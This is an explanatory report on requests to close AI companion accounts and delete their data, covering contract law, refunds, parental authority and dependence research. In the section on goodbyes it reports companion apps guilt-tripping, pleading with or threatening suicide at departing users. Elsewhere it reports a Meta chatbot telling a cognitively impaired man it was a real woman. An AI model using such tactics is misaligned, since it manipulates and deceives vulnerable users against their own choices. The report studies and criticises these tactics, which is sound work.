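# Requests to close an AI account and delete its data: contracts, relatives and duties of care

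## The requests and the people involved

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for company, comfort or romance. Some are apps built for the purpose, such as Replika and Character.AI. *Stealing Hearts, and Data* (Browning, 2026) cites counts of more than 40 million users for Replika and more than 25 million for Character.AI. People also use general assistants such as ChatGPT this way. The software answers at any hour, stores details from earlier conversations and usually keeps a consistent personality. Some users come to rely on it more than they want to, and try to leave. Sometimes a parent, partner or sibling wants the account closed while the user wants to keep it.

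Requests go to the provider, the company that runs the AI service. The user is the person who holds the account and talks to the AI. The requester is whoever asks the provider to close the account and delete its data, and may not be the user.

The following case is invented. Mara, who is 34, has paid $120 for a year of a companion app and talks to it for five hours a day. In the fourth month, her brother writes to ask the provider to close her account and delete every chat, though Mara herself has not asked for anything.

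### What the brother is asking for

He names two actions in his email, but a support agent who wanted to help could easily take five. These differ considerably in what remains afterwards.

| Act | What changes | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling payment | The subscription stops renewing. The account and chats stay. | Yes. The user subscribes again, perhaps at a new price. |
| Suspension | The provider blocks access and leaves the data in place. | Yes. The provider lifts the block. |
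| Closure (also "deactivation", when it is meant to last) | The account and its contract end for good. | Only if the provider allows a grace period. A new account starts empty. |
| Data deletion | The provider erases chats, memories and personal details. | No, once the backup copies have gone too. |
| Memory reset | The software loses what it had stored about the user. The account stays open. | In part. The user can supply the details again. |

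Each of these five acts can happen without the others. If Mara cancels payment in month four, she will normally keep her access for the remaining eight months of the year, which are worth $80. A provider can close an account and keep the chats, or delete the chats and leave the account open. Removing the app from a phone does none of the five, and many people learn this only when their card is charged again.

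Mara might experience a memory reset as a serious loss, even though she would keep her account and her money, and only cancellation looks milder in the table. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) argues that stored memory gives a user the sense of a shared past with a companion, so wiping it can feel like losing the companion itself. An export made beforehand would save the transcripts, but it would not give her a companion that responds.

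The brother has asked the provider to close his sister's account and delete its data, the two actions that are hardest to reverse. If he is wrong about her, the provider can restore little of what she lost.

### The contract and who is in it

The account contract consists of the terms of service that the user accepted, together with any paid subscription. The provider offers the service on published terms, and the user accepts by ticking a box or by pressing a button beside a notice that pressing it means agreement. Common-law countries also require each side to give something of value, which lawyers call consideration. Mara gives $120, and the provider gives a year of access. Courts can usually find consideration in a free account too, such as the user's promise to follow the rules. The terms can bind a user who never read them if the screen gave reasonable notice of them and the user did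 something that signalled agreement. Terms behind a faint link at the foot of a page are therefore much easier to challenge.

The contract is between Mara and the provider. The companion is not a party, whatever Mara feels she owes it, because software cannot make a promise that a court would enforce. If she subscribed through an app store, the store may collect the money under its own terms, which is one reason that stopping the payment can leave the account open.

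Mara's brother is not a party to her contract. Under the common-law rule of privity, a contract creates rights and duties only for the people who made it, and an outsider cannot enforce, change or end it. Civil-law systems start from a similar rule. One exception is a contract made for the benefit of a third person, who may then be able to enforce it, but Mara did not buy the app for her brother's benefit. Another is that someone can act for a party under legal authority, a power that the law recognises, such as a parent's, a guardian's or an agent's. Being an adult's brother does not confer such a power, and neither does paying the bill. If he had bought the subscription as a present, he might have a claim about his money, but Mara would still be the person who accepted the terms and holds the account.

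Privity means that the brother cannot insist, but it does not stop the provider from reading his email, contacting Mara, or using powers that the terms already give it, which commonly include a right to suspend accounts. Privity also does not limit obligations that arise outside the contract, such as those under data protection law or a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm to someone. Mara's chats probably contain a fair amount about her brother as well, and any claim he has over those details does not depend on hers.

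### What emotional dependence is

The brother might write that his sister is dependent on the app. Emotional dependence here means relying on an AI for comfort or company and finding it hard to cut back, even when the reliance does harm.

Researchers do not define dependence on AI consistently. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies and found that some treat dependence and addiction as synonyms and others treat them as different conditions. They separate emotional dependence, compulsive use and cognitive over-reliance (habitually letting the machine do one's thinking), but accept that one person can show all three. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a severe definition that includes craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission and self-deception. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial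 intelligence chatbots*, uses a milder one, a perceived need for the chatbot that does not necessarily involve loss of control or clear damage to daily life. Vasiliu also ranks dependence above "problematic use", which does involve damage or distress, so the ranking is not quite consistent with the definition. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) uses a questionnaire on which people rate statements such as "I am deeply emotionally dependent on interacting with the AI."

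Vasiliu notes that neither of the two main psychiatric manuals, DSM-5-TR and ICD-11, recognises a disorder of chatbot use. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes a review of 12 studies that found too little evidence to call these bonds either true attachment or a behavioural addiction. The brother therefore has no recognised diagnosis of chatbot dependence to attach to his email, and no doctor could properly write one if the provider insisted on it.

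His figure of five hours a day is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) surveyed 114 adults again a year after recording why they used AI. They define problematic use as use that a person finds difficult to regulate and that interferes with the rest of life. People with stronger motives of every kind scored higher on it a year later, and what they used the AI for explained more of that link than how often they used it. The warning sign was using AI to manage feelings. The sample is small, and the score leaves out failed attempts to cut down, which the survey covered under a separate heading. Still, the result fits clinical experience. Vasiliu describes a 50-year-old man who spent about two hours a day with five virtual lovers, all modelled on one idol, and whose sleep and work suffered. Mara could spend five hours a day and suffer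 less than he did. Her brother would do better to tell the provider that she has tried to cut down and failed, or that she has stopped going to work.

Even a full account of someone's chatbot use may not establish whether they are addicted. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) examined 185 reports, some of them second-hand, and coded intensive use, addiction, romantic attachment and belief in AI consciousness separately. Raters agreed only moderately on addiction after correction for chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement). A support agent with one email from a relative is unlikely to judge addiction more reliably.

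Dependence is also different from a lack of capacity, the legal ability to understand and make a particular decision. Courts in many countries presume that an adult has capacity, and they assess whether the person can understand the facts relevant to that decision, weigh them and reach a choice. Mara may know exactly how much sleep and money she loses to the app and keep it anyway, just as people with full capacity keep smoking. Browning describes a different kind of case, that of Thongbue Wongbandue, who was 76 and had had cognitive deficits since a stroke. Messages from a Meta chatbot repeatedly assured him that he was talking to a real woman and gave him an address. In March 2025 he set out to meet her, despite his family's concern, and died after an accident on the way. Deficits like his raise the question of capacity without settling it, even when the person has used the chatbot for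 only a week and could easily give it up.

A user can be dependent on an AI without having a delusion, which is a fixed false belief that survives the evidence against it. Namvarpour and colleagues analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a classifier had marked as relevant to teenagers. Users who knew that the AI was artificial still felt guilt, a sense of obligation, or grief. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, lists emotional dependency and "delusional spirals" as separate harms.

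Mara's capacity to decide would be in question if she believed that closing the account would kill a living person, because she would be deciding about something that could not happen. If she knows the AI is software and would miss it badly, she is weighing the real choice, and her answer deserves the respect that an adult's answer normally gets.

### How common it is

Nobody has a good count. Published figures range from about one person in 700 to about one in three, mostly because they measure different things.

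The large figures measure use. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports an Elon University survey from May 2026 in which 27% of American adults who use the internet had used AI for social or emotional purposes in the previous six months. The criteria were very broad, and anyone who had used a chatbot for their own amusement could qualify. The survey's methodology, also titled *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), explains that YouGov screened some 4,000 people to find 1,000 who qualified. A 2026 Pew survey cited by JCOTS found that 14% of US adults use chatbots for companionship or emotional support, which is probably closer to what most people would mean by social or emotional use. Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) found that 35% of US adults had tried a companion app and 8% called themselves frequent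 users. Younger people report more use. Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, of whom 33% had used AI as a companion.

Surveys that ask about attachment get lower numbers. Among the social and emotional users in the Imagining the Digital Future Center survey, 24% (roughly 6.5% of adult internet users) said they would miss talking to AI about personal matters "a lot", and 36% said they would not miss it at all. Verasight's *Almost no one has bonded emotionally with an AI chatbot* (2025) reports a similar figure, with 6% of US adults saying they had ever felt an emotional or romantic connection with a chatbot. But people who would miss these conversations a lot may still be able to cut down on them.

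The closest figure to a measure of dependence is OpenAI's estimate, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), that 0.15% of users active in a given week show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI looked for patterns such as exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. It counted possible psychosis or mania separately, at 0.07%, with some overlap. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people a week.

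This is probably the best number available, but it is not very good. It is more than a year old, rests on OpenAI's own definitions and covers only what people typed in a given week. OpenAI also warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved. The number describes users of a general assistant, and the rate is presumably higher among people who have paid for a companion. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 conversations with Anthropic's Claude, but they counted conversations rather than people, and vulnerability covers far more than dependence. Surveys of students give much higher rates. Vasiliu cites 17% among Chinese adolescents, rising to 24% after a semester, and 33% among 248 undergraduates in Zimbabwe. The Zimbabwean study dealt largely with academic harm, which suggests that the students relied on AI more for schoolwork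 than for emotional support.

Makers of general-purpose chatbots will receive requests like the brother's, as will makers of companion apps. JCOTS cites a British government finding that only 5% of people who turned to AI for emotional support used a chatbot marketed for companionship, while most used a general-purpose one such as ChatGPT.

### Five changes to the facts

Mara's case changes character when one fact in it changes.

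- Mara asks for closure and deletion herself. The user and the requester are now the same person.
- Mara is 15. The contract may bind her less firmly, and a parent may have legal authority over the account. Her brother still has none merely by being her brother.
- A court has appointed a guardian for Mara, and the guardian makes the request. A great deal then depends on which decisions the court order covers.
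- The brother reports that Mara has threatened to harm herself. His email now gives the provider notice, which is information that makes it aware of a specific risk and that can later be used to show what it knew.
- The brother is controlling Mara. The app may be the one place where she describes how he treats her, and the chats he wants deleted may be evidence against him. The provider might even be under a legal hold, an obligation to keep data for that reason.

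A controlling brother can send exactly the same email as a frightened one, and the provider may have nothing else to go on. This is a problem for anyone who wants providers to defer to worried families.

Mara has accepted the account contract's terms and paid for the whole year. Can the contract block her own request to leave? If she wants to stay, can someone else's request override the contract?

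## When users ask to close their own account

Suppose Mara herself asks the provider to close her account in the fourth month. Eight months of her contract remain, but that gives the provider no good reason to refuse. The contract allows her to use the app but does not require her to. She has paid in full, so the provider loses nothing it bargained for if she never opens the app again.

The answer would be the same if she had agreed to pay $10 a month for a year and still owed eight payments. The provider might have a claim for some of that money, which it could pursue like any other debt after closing the account. Keeping an unused account open would not help it collect.

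The contract can still settle questions about money and dates. If Mara paid monthly and the terms required a month's notice, she might owe another $10 after asking to leave, but the provider could cut off her access the same day. The terms may also cover in-app currency she bought but never spent.

A short delay is defensible only to confirm that the request comes from Mara. Her brother may know her password, and within minutes he could delete data she would badly want back. Sending a confirmation to her registered email address removes most of that risk. Requiring her to phone during office hours adds little security and mostly frustrates her.

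### What Mara would get back

Her refund depends on the rule that applies and on when she leaves.

| Rule | When she leaves | Calculation | Refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refund | After four months | None | $0 |
| Pro rata refund | After four months | $120 × 8/12 | $80 |
| EU withdrawal from a service begun at her request | Day 7 | $120 − ($120 × 7/365) | About $117.70 |

The first two rules usually come from the account contract. Under a no-refund term, Mara can't recover the $80 she paid for her eight remaining months, whether she closes the account or keeps it and ignores it, so the money is a poor reason to keep an app she is trying to leave. She may still feel that closing the account wastes the money, and a cancellation screen that reminds her of the remaining months would exploit that feeling.

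### Withdrawing within 14 days

The third rule, in the European Union's *Directive 2011/83/EU* (2011), gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from a contract made at a distance, which covers most subscriptions bought online. They need not give a reason, and for a service the period runs from the day they make the contract. If Mara asked for access at once and withdraws on day 7, she owes $2.30 for the seven days. The provider must calculate this from the total price she agreed to, so it cannot bill that week at a higher monthly rate. It has 14 days to repay the rest.

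Mara owes even the $2.30 only if she expressly asked for the service to start early and the provider had told her about both the right to withdraw and the charge. Otherwise she gets the full $120 back. If the provider never mentions the right, the withdrawal period runs for another 12 months. Mara could then withdraw in month four and recover all $120, $40 more than a pro rata refund.

This might matter for companion apps in particular. The AI Accountability Lab's *AI Companions* (2026), a policy brief from Trinity College Dublin, reports that Replika's and Paradot's terms apply Californian law and Nomi's apply Maryland law, wherever the user lives. A provider that wrote its terms without European users in mind may also have left out the notice about withdrawal, though the lab did not report that any had. Mara should look through her sign-up emails before she accepts $80.

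Free accounts can qualify too, if the provider uses the person's data for more than running the service or complying with the law. After a withdrawal the provider may disable the account. Data protection law, which includes a right to erasure with exceptions, largely determines what happens to the chats.

### Digital service or digital content

Mara's $117.70 refund depends on the app being a "digital service". She loses her right to withdraw from a service contract only once the provider has performed all of it, which would take a year, so on day 7 she can still withdraw and get nearly all her money back. If the app were "digital content", she could lose the right, and with it the refund, as soon as supply began, provided that she had agreed to the early start, acknowledged that she was giving up the right, and received a confirmation.

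Providers prefer the second label. Sky Österreich, a broadcaster with a streaming service, made new subscribers click to accept that the contract would start at once and that they would lose the right to withdraw. An Austrian consumer association challenged the term. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Advocate General opinion in case of Sky Österreich Fernsehen GmbH*, the association argued that streaming was a service, and Sky that it was content. The Court of Justice of the EU (2026) sided with the association in July 2026.

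According to Inside Privacy's *CJEU Decides When Streaming Subscriptions Are Subject to the Right of Withdrawal*, a streaming subscription is a digital service when it is dynamic and goes beyond the stable provision of specific content. In *CJEU on the Right of Withdrawal for Streaming Subscriptions*, the law firm E+H highlights continuous updating, monitoring of user activity, and recommendations based on that activity.

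A companion app seems to fit that description better than Sky does. The software composes each reply when the user writes, stores personal details and adapts to them, and it has no fixed catalogue that Mara could have bought. The Court has not ruled on a chatbot, so some doubt remains. Digital content is a more plausible label for things sold once, such as a set of pictures to download or an outfit for the avatar. Mara might therefore be able to withdraw from her subscription but have no right to return the outfit.

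### The withdrawal button

The European Union's *Directive 2023/2673* (2023) requires websites and apps to provide a withdrawal function from 19 June 2026. Previously, a provider could honour the right of withdrawal and still hide the form. Under the text published by the Council of the EU, the provider must label the function "withdraw from contract here", or something equally clear, and display it prominently throughout the withdrawal period. The consumer gives their name, identifies the contract, chooses where the confirmation should go, and presses a second button marked "confirm withdrawal". The provider must then send a receipt showing the date and time, which is useful because the consumer has to prove that they withdrew in time.

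EU directives take effect through national law. K&L Gates' *New EU Withdrawal Button Requirement* (2026) describes the button as in force in every member state, but Lexgo's *New mandatory withdrawal button for B2C webshops*, written shortly before the deadline, reported that Belgium had not yet passed its law. A Belgian user who cannot find the button can still withdraw by email, since any unequivocal statement is enough.

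The withdrawal button would not normally help Mara in month four, because providers need to show it only while the right of withdrawal lasts. Hogan Lovells' *EU consumer protection law update* traces the idea to Germany's older *Kündigungsbutton*, a button for cancelling existing contracts. That button would be more useful to her, although pressing it does not by itself entitle anyone to a refund.

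### British and American rules

Britain kept the 14-day right to cancel when it left the EU. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 adds rules for subscriptions, including reminders before renewal, a simple way to end the contract, and a second cooling-off period when a free trial becomes paid or a yearly contract renews. Ministers postponed these rules until autumn 2026 at the earliest, so whether they help a particular subscriber depends on when they start and which contracts they cover. They would give Mara a second chance to leave if her subscription renewed for another year, but no general right to a refund in month four.

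The United States has no general federal right to withdraw from an online subscription. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 covers subscriptions that renew unless the customer objects. It requires sellers to disclose the important terms clearly, obtain express informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop recurring charges. The Act would help Mara stop the next $120 charge, but it does not require the provider to return the last $80 or to close her account.

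The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces that Act, tried to go further in 2024 with its "click-to-cancel" rule, which would have required companies to make cancelling at least as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in July 2025, days before its main provisions were due to apply, because the FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis of costs and benefits that the law required. The court ruled only on that procedural failure, and the 2010 Act remained in force. The FTC relied on the Act two months later in a $2.5 billion settlement with Amazon over how the company enrolled Prime members and handled their cancellations.

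California has laws on closing accounts as well as on stopping payments. Assembly Bill 656, signed in 2025, requires large social media platforms to offer a clear button for deleting an account and to treat its use as a request to delete personal information. It probably does not cover most chatbots, because it applies only to platforms with more than $100 million in yearly revenue, and its definition of a social media platform depends on users interacting with one another. ChatGPT easily meets the revenue test, but people mainly use it to talk to software rather than to each other.

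Linky comes closer on the second test because its human users can also message each other, as *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) found. But its revenue may well be too low, since a TechCrunch forecast cited in the paper put the 2025 revenue of all companion apps together at about $120 million. Californians who pay for a chatbot have more use for the state's automatic renewal law, which lets people who subscribed online cancel online, whatever the product.

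None of these laws was written with companions in mind, unlike China's rule on leaving a companion service.

### Deleting an account in practice

According to OpenAI's *Deleting your ChatGPT account*, users on the web can delete their account by opening Settings, choosing Account and then Delete, entering the account's email address or phone number, typing DELETE and confirming. In the phone apps, the option is under Data controls. People who cannot sign in can use a separate Privacy Portal if they can verify the account's email address or phone number. OpenAI deletes the data within 30 days, except for a limited set that it may keep longer where the law requires or permits it. Nobody can reactivate a deleted account.

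Deleting a ChatGPT account cancels a subscription that OpenAI bills directly, but a subscription bought through Apple continues until the user cancels it with Apple. OpenAI advises people who pay through Google Play to check and cancel their subscription there before deleting the account. Someone who deletes the account without cancelling a subscription through the store can go on paying for an account that no longer exists. The safe order is to cancel the subscription, export anything worth keeping, delete the account, and check the next card statement.

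Companion apps sold through the same stores have the same billing problem. Since 2022, Apple has required apps that let people create an account to let them start deleting it inside the app, and Google Play requires a way to do this on the web as well. Replika and Character.AI both offer deletion in their settings. Finding out how to stop paying can be harder. Rauh and colleagues bought subscriptions to five companion apps (Linky, Replika, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi) and went through the steps for cancelling them. They found that all but Nomi lacked clear information about how to unsubscribe.

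Deleting an account also does little to stop a user from coming back. OpenAI lets people reuse an email address after 30 days, and they can use ChatGPT in the meantime without logging in. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) paraphrases a Reddit user who repeatedly deleted the Character.AI app, which left the account open, then reinstalled it when the urge returned and felt guilty each time.

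### What companions reply to a goodbye

Besides the buttons and bills discussed so far, a companion app has another obstacle. If the user tells the companion that she is leaving, she then has to read its reply.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found that users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three sets of chat records, and in more than half of the most engaged conversations. They then tested six popular apps, collecting 200 replies from each. A language model played the user for four exchanges and sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and two of the researchers classified the app's reply.

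Five of the six apps produced manipulative replies, at rates of 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The most common kind suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others expressed hurt, hinted at a secret or described physically holding the user back. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none. The study's 37% average excludes Flourish and would fall to 31% with it included. The abstract also refers to "1,200 real farewells", although a language model wrote the user's side of every conversation.

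De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. Some received a polite farewell and the others received one of five manipulative replies. All five kept people longer. The most effective hinted at something still to come: "before you go, I want to say one more thing." People who saw it stayed for an average of 98 seconds and sent 3.6 further messages, compared with 16 seconds and 0.23 messages in the polite group. The paper's summary cites "up to 14×" more engagement, though the time people stayed rose about sixfold.

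Curiosity explained much of the effect of that hint, and anger led people to write more in all five groups. Enjoyment explained none of it. In a sample of 250 people who kept typing after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were polite.

These participants had used the companion for a quarter of an hour and were leaving a chat, so we can't infer from the experiment how many people give up on closing an account. Guilt had no measurable effect on them. It might affect Mara more after four months, given the guilt that Namvarpour and colleagues found among Reddit users. In a further experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to abandon the app, so they may not be good for business.

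Evidence about ending a whole relationship comes from far fewer people. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people aged 18 to 26 who were or had been in a romance with an AI, and most also shared parts of their chats. Six of the relationships had ended. The study shows how an AI companion can resist a breakup, but not how often this happens, because the researchers did not select people for having tried to leave.

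One woman wanted to break up with a jealous Character.AI character, which begged her to stay and threatened suicide. She knew it was not a real person but was still scared enough to avoid another AI relationship. A second woman had decided to delete her companion app after an exam, but the farewell conversation made her doubt the decision. When she logged in again years later for the study, the companion said it had missed her. A man who tried to give up Kindroid went back, drawn by his companions' moving faces.

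Rauh and colleagues tested how apps respond to the kind of announcement Mara might make. They chose five apps with large user bases from a list of more than 130 and recorded scripted sessions on each, before and after paying. In one message, they said they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Replika's reply included "what's making you want to cancel our chats?", Linky's included "Why would you do that?" and Nomi's included "Wait, please don't go!" HiWaifu's reply was mildly guilt-inducing but had the character walk away, and Paradot produced a picture of a blank face. The researchers took only one reply from each app, in November 2025, so these examples don't show how often each app responds this way.

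Their count of dark patterns in the interfaces is more systematic. They define a dark pattern as a design that alters people's choices or information to benefit the designer at the user's expense, whether or not anyone intended it. For most of the audit, two researchers annotated each app and then compared notes. They recorded 276 dark patterns: 87 in how the apps presented information, 100 in how they presented choices, and 89 of other kinds. More than half of the 100 presented options unequally, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X". The total mixes serious and trivial cases, and the annotators disagreed about 23 of them, often over where ordinary marketing ends. The count is better evidence that these designs are widespread than of how much harm each one does.

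The AI Accountability Lab treats the use of known manipulative designs as sufficient evidence of intent. That seems fair for a subscription page with lopsided buttons, since somebody chose their sizes. It is less convincing for a chatbot's replies, because a model trained on human conversation and romantic fiction could produce a clingy goodbye that nobody at the company asked for. Another user had created the character that threatened suicide, basing it on a mentally ill man in a novel. But Flourish's clean record suggests that a provider can prevent such replies if it wants to, whatever caused them.

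Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions accept the end of a relationship gracefully. Some users may want a proper ending, but *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about losing a companion, found that no major platform had deliberately designed one. A farewell scene could easily become another attempt to keep the customer, so it should be optional, and Mara should be able to close her account from the settings without telling the companion first.

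## When the requester has legal authority: parents, guardians and agents

Mara's brother has no power over her contract, but someone with legal authority to act for her might. Five kinds of requester can hold such authority for a user, each with different limits.

| Requester | Usual proof | What they can ask for | Where the authority stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent of a minor | Identity, relationship and the child's age | Limits on use, often closure, and in the US deletion of a under-13's data | It weakens during the teens and normally ends at 18 |
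| Court-appointed guardian | A certified copy of the court order | Whatever the order covers | Decisions the court left to the user |
| Holder of a power of attorney | The signed document | The acts it authorises | A user with capacity can revoke it |
| Agent under privacy law | The user's signed permission | Access to data, or its deletion | Anything the user did not authorise |
| Executor | Death certificate and proof of appointment | Closure and an end to the bills | Private messages, unless the user consented or a court orders disclosure |

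Only a parent gets this authority from a family tie alone. Guardians and agents need a document, which support staff should read closely because it may cover less than the holder thinks.

### Contracts that a minor can disown

At 15, Mara could make a contract and then back out of it. In most common-law countries a minor's contract is voidable, so it stands until the minor cancels ("disaffirms") it. In the United States she can usually do so until she turns 18 and for a reasonable time afterwards, while the company stays bound. The usual exception is contracts for necessities such as food and lodging, and few judges would count a companion app as a necessity.

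Mara's refund would depend on the state. Under the traditional American rule, a minor who has nothing left to hand back recovers everything she paid, so Mara would get the full $120. Some states subtract the value of what she used, which would be $40 for four months at $10, leaving her with $80.

The right to disaffirm, or cancel, a contract belongs to the minor who made it. Parents often use this right on a child's behalf, especially in lawsuits, but it is less clear that they can do so when a 15-year-old wants to keep the contract.

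Disowning a contract also undoes it from the start, so a clause that limits the provider's liability should be undone too. Closing an account ends the contract only from that day, and clauses about disputes usually stay in force.

### The Character.AI arbitration dispute

That difference mattered to a mother in Texas who sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in December 2024, soon after Megan Garcia's suit in Florida. In *Testimony of A.F* (2025), the mother told a US Senate subcommittee that her autistic son had begun using the app in 2023 and had become paranoid, withdrawn and a danger to himself. She alleged that the company had forced the family into arbitration, a private hearing that replaces a court, under a contract that her son "supposedly signed when he was 15" and that capped the company's liability at $100. The company denied that the claims had legal merit.

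A.F. attached the company's March 2025 motion for arbitration, which does not mention the cap. According to the motion, her son created his account on 1 July 2023 under a false name and ticked a box beside a link to the terms. The second child in the suit, an 11-year-old girl, joined in August 2024 by pressing a button next to a similar notice. Character.AI argued that both children had made valid contracts and that parents who sue on a child's behalf are bound by what the child agreed to. It accepted that a minor can disown a contract, but argued that its terms left that question to the arbitrator. MLex's *Lawsuit against Character.AI in Texas should be sent to arbitration, Google argues* (2025) reports that Google and the founders also wanted arbitration, though the parents had never signed anything.

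Character.AI also argued, as a fallback, that the two children wanted to keep the benefits of a contract while rejecting its obligations, which a minor cannot do. Someone had used the girl's account three weeks after the suit began, and the family's complaint alleged that the boy would return to the app at the first chance he got. The parents had made that allegation to show harm, but the company cited it as a sign that he still wanted the service. In a footnote, it argued that addiction, even if proved, would make no difference. On this reasoning, the children least able to stop using an app would also be the least able to escape its terms, a perverse result for a rule meant to protect them.

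The courts never gave a full answer. A federal judge sent the claims to arbitration in April 2025. *US judge grants Character, Google requests to arbitrate chatbot safety claims* (MLex, 2025) reported that the judge's brief order referred only to reasons given orally. That October, *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (Mealey's, 2025) reported that one child's claims could return to court, after the family told the judge that an arbitrator had found the arbitration clause did not cover them. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several families' suits, including cases in Texas.

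Courts have ruled both ways in cases about other products. Haynes Boone (2025), a law firm, summarises a case from the same Texas district in which a boy had accepted the terms of a drone's app. The judge held that he had validly disowned them and refused to order arbitration. Vedder, another firm, describes a case in which a minor could not disown an app's arbitration agreement because the minor had kept using the app. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Holds That Minors Can Be Bound To Arbitration* (2025) describes a third case, in which a girl's lawyers had written to disown "all contracts" with a company, but the court still sent her claims to an arbitrator.

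Most of this doesn't matter to a parent who only wants the account closed, since a provider has little reason to insist on keeping a child as a customer. A parent who might sue should first save the chats, then disown the contract and have the account blocked at the same time.

### Deleting a young child's data

Parents have their clearest right over data when the child is under 13. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) and the FTC's rule under it apply to providers whose services are aimed at children under 13, and to other providers that actually know they are collecting data from a child that young. These providers generally need a parent's verifiable consent before collecting the data. The parent can then review what the provider holds, refuse further collection and order the provider to delete the data. The provider must take reasonable steps to check that it is dealing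 with the parent. If the parent orders deletion, the provider may also end the child's service, which can mean closing the account.

A provider can more easily claim that the rule does not apply if it does not know the user's age. The Texas complaint alleged that Character.AI had collected personal information from children under 13 without proper notice or consent, and A.F. testified that Apple's store rated the app 12+ when her son downloaded it. A parent should therefore state the child's date of birth in the first line of the email, so that the provider cannot easily claim not to know the child's age.

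COPPA gives no rights to the parents of a 15-year-old. In Europe the right to erasure belongs to the child, and whether a parent can use it depends on national law and often on the child's maturity. Britain's data protection regulator advises that a parent may act for a child who is mature enough to understand these rights if the child agrees or if doing so is evidently in the child's best interests.

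### Parental controls and the new state laws

For teenagers, providers and legislators have mostly given parents control over how the account works. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was letting parents link their accounts to a teenager's. At its launch in September 2025, the link let parents set hours when ChatGPT was unavailable and turn off features such as memory and voice. Parents could not read the chats, although OpenAI said it might alert them to signs of serious risk. Both parent and teenager had to accept the link, and the teenager could later remove it, though OpenAI would notify the parent. These controls suit families who cooperate, but do less for a parent whose child declines the link or uses ChatGPT without signing in.

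JCOTS counted 16 states that had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026, ten of them with specific provisions for minors. The *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) treats parental consent and tools as a separate category. Georgia's provisions on these are among the broader ones. According to PolicyRisk's *Georgia SB 540*, from July 2027 operators must offer minors or their parents tools to manage screen time, notifications, privacy and safety settings, and to restrict features that simulate relationships. A parent in Georgia could therefore ask for simulated romance to be turned off without losing homework help. The duty covers only accounts that the operator knows belong to minors.

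Nebraska distinguishes between younger and older children. Under Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1185* (2026), as introduced, operators would have to give parents of children under 13 tools to manage privacy and account settings. Parents of older minors would get related tools "as appropriate based on relevant risks", which initially leaves the operator to judge the risk. The legislature enacted the proposal later in 2026 as part of a larger bill, LB 525. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes Idaho's act as closely following Nebraska's.

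The Nebraska bill did not mention closing accounts. Account settings normally include deletion, so a parent could argue that a tool for managing those settings should include it too. But the bill left enforcement to the state's attorney general and gave parents no right to sue, so an operator that disagreed would probably be challenged only by the attorney general, if at all.

Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that California's governor signed a package of children's online safety laws in September 2026 that includes limits on chatbot sessions. The KIDS Act, which has passed the U.S. House, would require platforms to provide parental controls for minors' accounts. JCOTS recommends that Virginia ensure minors can link their account to a parent's, with the strictest settings on by default and parents able to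 loosen them. Strict defaults would help children whose parents never open the settings page, and most parents probably never do.

### A teenager's privacy at home

A.F.'s case is the strongest argument for letting parents read the chats. She and her husband had already used screen-time limits and parental controls. By her account, she learned what was happening only when she took her son's phone and found the conversations, some of which had turned him against his parents. If the provider had closed the account and told her nothing, the conversations would have ended, but she and his doctors might never have learned what was in them.

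Other teenagers have good reasons to keep a parent out of their accounts. A girl of 15 might ask an AI companion whether what her father does to her is normal, or tell it she is gay when her parents would throw her out if they knew. If the provider sends her parents the transcript, it cannot undo the disclosure. Checking that the requester is her father does not protect her, because a violent father can prove that too.

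The best compromise is to let parents control a teenager's access without giving them the transcripts. A parent of a 15-year-old could have the account limited, suspended or closed. The chats would stay private unless the teenager agreed to share them, a court ordered their disclosure, or the provider saw a serious danger that the parent needed to know about. Deletion should wait, because an abusive parent has an obvious motive to ask for it. Under this arrangement A.F. would have depended on the provider to notice the danger and alert her, which is a real drawback. It still seems better than giving every parent a right to read everything, because a worried parent can often look at the phone and a teenager can't undo a disclosure.

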